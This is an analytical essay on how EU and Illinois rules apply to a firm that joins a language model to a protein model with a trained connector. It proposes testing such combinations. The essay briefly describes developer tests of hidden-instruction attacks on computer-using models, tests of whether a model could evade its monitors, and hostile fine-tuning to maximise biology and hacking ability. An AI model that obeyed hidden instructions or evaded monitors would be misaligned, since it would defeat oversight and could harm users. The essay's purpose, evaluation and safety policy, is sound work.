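| Training data and test results of the original models | The two developers | Finding out what each model had already learned and which dangers its developer checked |
| Running system, with its prompts, filters and logs | The firm, on another company's servers | Testing the system as customers use it, and investigating incidents |

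The firm can provide most of this. If the licence prevents it from handing over the protein model, it can still let the auditor run tests on the firm's machines. The protein model's training data is harder to get because the firm never had it.

If the firm used a language model through an online service, it could not train a connector like CALM's, and it would depend on the service's owner. Davis and colleagues mention Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. With downloaded weights, the firm at least knows that it is running the same model it tested.

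Suppose a customer finds that the system gives detailed help with toxins. The language model's developer may have tested refusals only with text. The protein model's owner may never have considered refusals, because that model produces numbers, not advice. The firm may have tested only whether the answers about proteins were accurate. All three could have done competent work without anyone testing whether the assembled system would give this kind of help.

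### The firm's duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, treats models and systems separately. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the law's definitions. Under point 63, a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into other systems. Under point 66, a general-purpose AI system is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. Davis and colleagues cite these two points the wrong way round.

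The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the first definition. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which lists Commission guidance up to July 2026, includes no newer version.

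A model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and if its training took more than 10^23 operations. For language models, the guidelines estimate the number of operations (the training compute) as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The language model in the example took 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, so it qualifies and its developer has duties under the Act. The protein model probably does not qualify at any size, because it cannot generate text. The guidelines exclude a weather model for the same reason.

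The firm is what the Act calls a downstream provider, a company that builds an AI model into a system. It must meet the Act's requirements for AI systems, which are heavier if the system's use counts as high-risk, but it may have little information about the language model. Developers must normally give downstream providers documentation of the model and record its training, testing and evaluation results for the authorities. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from both duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. These exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. An open-weight model does not qualify for the exemption if, for example, its licence forbids commercial use.

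### Whether a connector could make the firm a model provider

According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model.

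For the firm, one-third would be 2.4 × 10^23 operations. The connector is small, but training it also means running both frozen models on every token. A generous estimate therefore counts all 10.2 billion weights:

6 × 10.2 billion × 1 billion tokens ≈ 6.1 × 10^19 operations

This is less than one ten-thousandth of the original training compute. The firm would have to train the connector on about 3.9 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A larger connector would add little to the total, because most of the computation takes place in the frozen models.

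The real Cache-to-Cache fuser, which has 478 million weights and was trained on 500,000 examples, gives a similar result. An unnamed model in the guidelines has 600 million weights, the same number as the fuser's receiver, and took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train. If each example had 1,000 tokens, training the fuser with both models running would have taken about 5 × 10^18 operations. One-third of the unnamed model's training compute is roughly 9,000 times as much.

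If a company cannot determine or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission uses fixed thresholds instead, about 3.3 × 10^22 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk. Training the firm's connector took less than 1/500 of the lower threshold.

The compute used to train the attached model might make a difference. When a developer combines existing weights, for instance by merging two models, the guidelines count the compute that went into those weights towards the combined model's cumulative total. They do not mention learned connectors. Suppose two language models each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train. Neither exceeds 10^25, the level above which the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk, but their combined total does. If regulators treated the joined pair as one model, it would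 exceed the threshold however little compute the connector took to train. They might equally decide that the two frozen models are still two models in one system.

The one-third figure is only an "indicative criterion" in the guidelines, so a connector that took little compute to train but greatly changed what a model can do might still meet the underlying test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible and says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one-third of the original compute. A small firm that read this would reasonably conclude that it did not have a provider's duties.

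In this case, compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a system. The Commission chose the threshold because it expects a modification of that size to cause a significant change. Even if it does, smaller modifications may do so too. CALM's connector needed much less training than the two models it joined, but it let them do arithmetic on code words, which neither could do alone.

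The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion now and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Even a firm that met it would have to document only its own modification, although it would have further duties if the original model posed systemic risk.

### What the Illinois audits cover

Illinois has gone further than other American states in requiring outside audits. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, makes Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. It also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. The audits begin in 2028. The House passed the bill by 110 votes to none, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows no House amendments to the Senate's text.

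The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The language model in the example was trained with about 1/140 of that number. The audit duty applies only to developers of frontier models whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The biotechnology firm is far below both thresholds, so the Act does not cover it.

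The Act is harder to apply to a large company that attaches a connector to a frontier model. Its count of operations includes the original training run and any "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". One could argue that training a connector therefore counts as training a frontier model, because the original run already exceeds the limit. It seems more natural to read the law as covering whoever carried out the original run, but the wording leaves room for doubt.

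The original developer's audit might cover composed systems indirectly. The Act defines "deploy" to include making a model available for "combination with other software". Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from such a combination only if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. A developer applying this definition should therefore consider what others might attach to its model.

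The Illinois law does not require a developer to test its model in combination with other models. The auditor must report on whether the developer substantially complied with its duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, and on its internal controls. An auditor could therefore approve a developer even if nobody had tested its model with another one attached. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the requirement as "safety audits of frontier AI models", which could be misread to mean that auditors will test the models.

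The Illinois audits largely meet the first aerospace condition, because neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The law also refers to generally accepted auditing standards, which partly meets the second condition, although Davis and colleagues found little agreement on standards for AI. The law does not meet the third, because an audit of a company's procedures need not include a test of the system.

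The access terms may be more useful as a precedent. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to work on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. The same arrangement could let an auditor examine the firm's protein model while its owner keeps control of the weights.

### What developers test before release

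Developers often test a language model both alone and with tools. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes tests in which a model operates a computer while attackers hide instructions in the material it reads. It also covers tests of dangerous biological knowledge on versions without the usual safety training. OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-6 Astra could evade its monitors, discussed earlier, covered the model and the monitors together.

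Open-weight models need a further test, because their developer cannot stop anyone from retraining them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers including Eric Wallace and Olivia Watkins trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

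The gpt-oss study is a much better basis for releasing weights than a test of the original model alone, because it includes both hostile modification and tools. But neither it nor the Claude tests described above included a model connected to a specialist model through a trained connector.

Hostile fine-tuning may often be a reasonable substitute for testing the assembled system. Full fine-tuning beat CALM's connector on several tests, so a developer that fine-tunes its own model aggressively may learn roughly how capable a connector could make it. This works less well when the specialist model has information that the fine-tuning data lacks, as with CALM's code words. The same could be true of a protein model trained on data that the language model's developer does not have.

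### Who should have to test the combination

Developers of language models have a good reason to resist a duty to test every combination. With 1,000 open language models and 1,000 specialist models, there are a million possible pairs, and each pair can be connected in many ways. Most of these combinations will never be built, and a developer may not hear about those that are. The theorem that safe parts can form an unsafe whole is a reason to test combinations, but it doesn't make testing all of them practical.

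Small integrators have a different objection. A firm with a dozen employees cannot pay for the kind of audit that Illinois requires of companies with revenue above $500 million. If heavy duties applied to every modification, many firms would stop adapting open models or rely on a few large suppliers. The Commission shares some of this concern and wants conditions that the many affected companies can check easily.

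Current rules can leave the assembled system unexamined. In the example, the language model's developer may be exempt from documenting its tests, the protein model's owner has no duties as a general-purpose provider, and training the connector takes thousands of times too little compute for the firm to count as such a provider. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. Only the firm knows the combination exists, so it is the natural party to test it first.

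One possible rule would require anyone who puts a learned connector into service to run the language model's main safety tests with the connector on and again with it off. They would also add some tests in the specialist's field, such as requests about toxins. If harmful answers or dangerous abilities increased with the connector on by more than chance would explain, an outside auditor would have to examine the system. The rule would limit testing to combinations that people actually use. A firm that can train a connector can probably afford the few thousand requests per hazard that this takes, although judging the answers would cost more.

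This rule would also need the suppliers' cooperation. The language model's developer would have to share its safety tests and results, even if its model is open-source. Publishing every test question would let people train models to pass, so developers could give some questions only to approved auditors. Neumann and Singh note a similar risk with safety prompts, which can help attackers if they become public. The specialist's owner would have to license its model on terms that allow auditors confidential access. Davis and colleagues point to medical devices, where regulators get full access to audited systems through a shared international programme.

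Before replacing the one-third threshold, regulators should find out how well compute predicts changes in behaviour. They could collect test results from before and after many modifications, including both connectors and ordinary fine-tuning, and record how much compute each one used. If connectors that used little compute rarely altered refusals or dangerous abilities, the threshold would be a sensible way to spare small firms. If they often did, a measured change in behaviour would be a better trigger for further duties. The Commission has said it will revise its guidelines in the light of practical experience, and it could use these results to do so.
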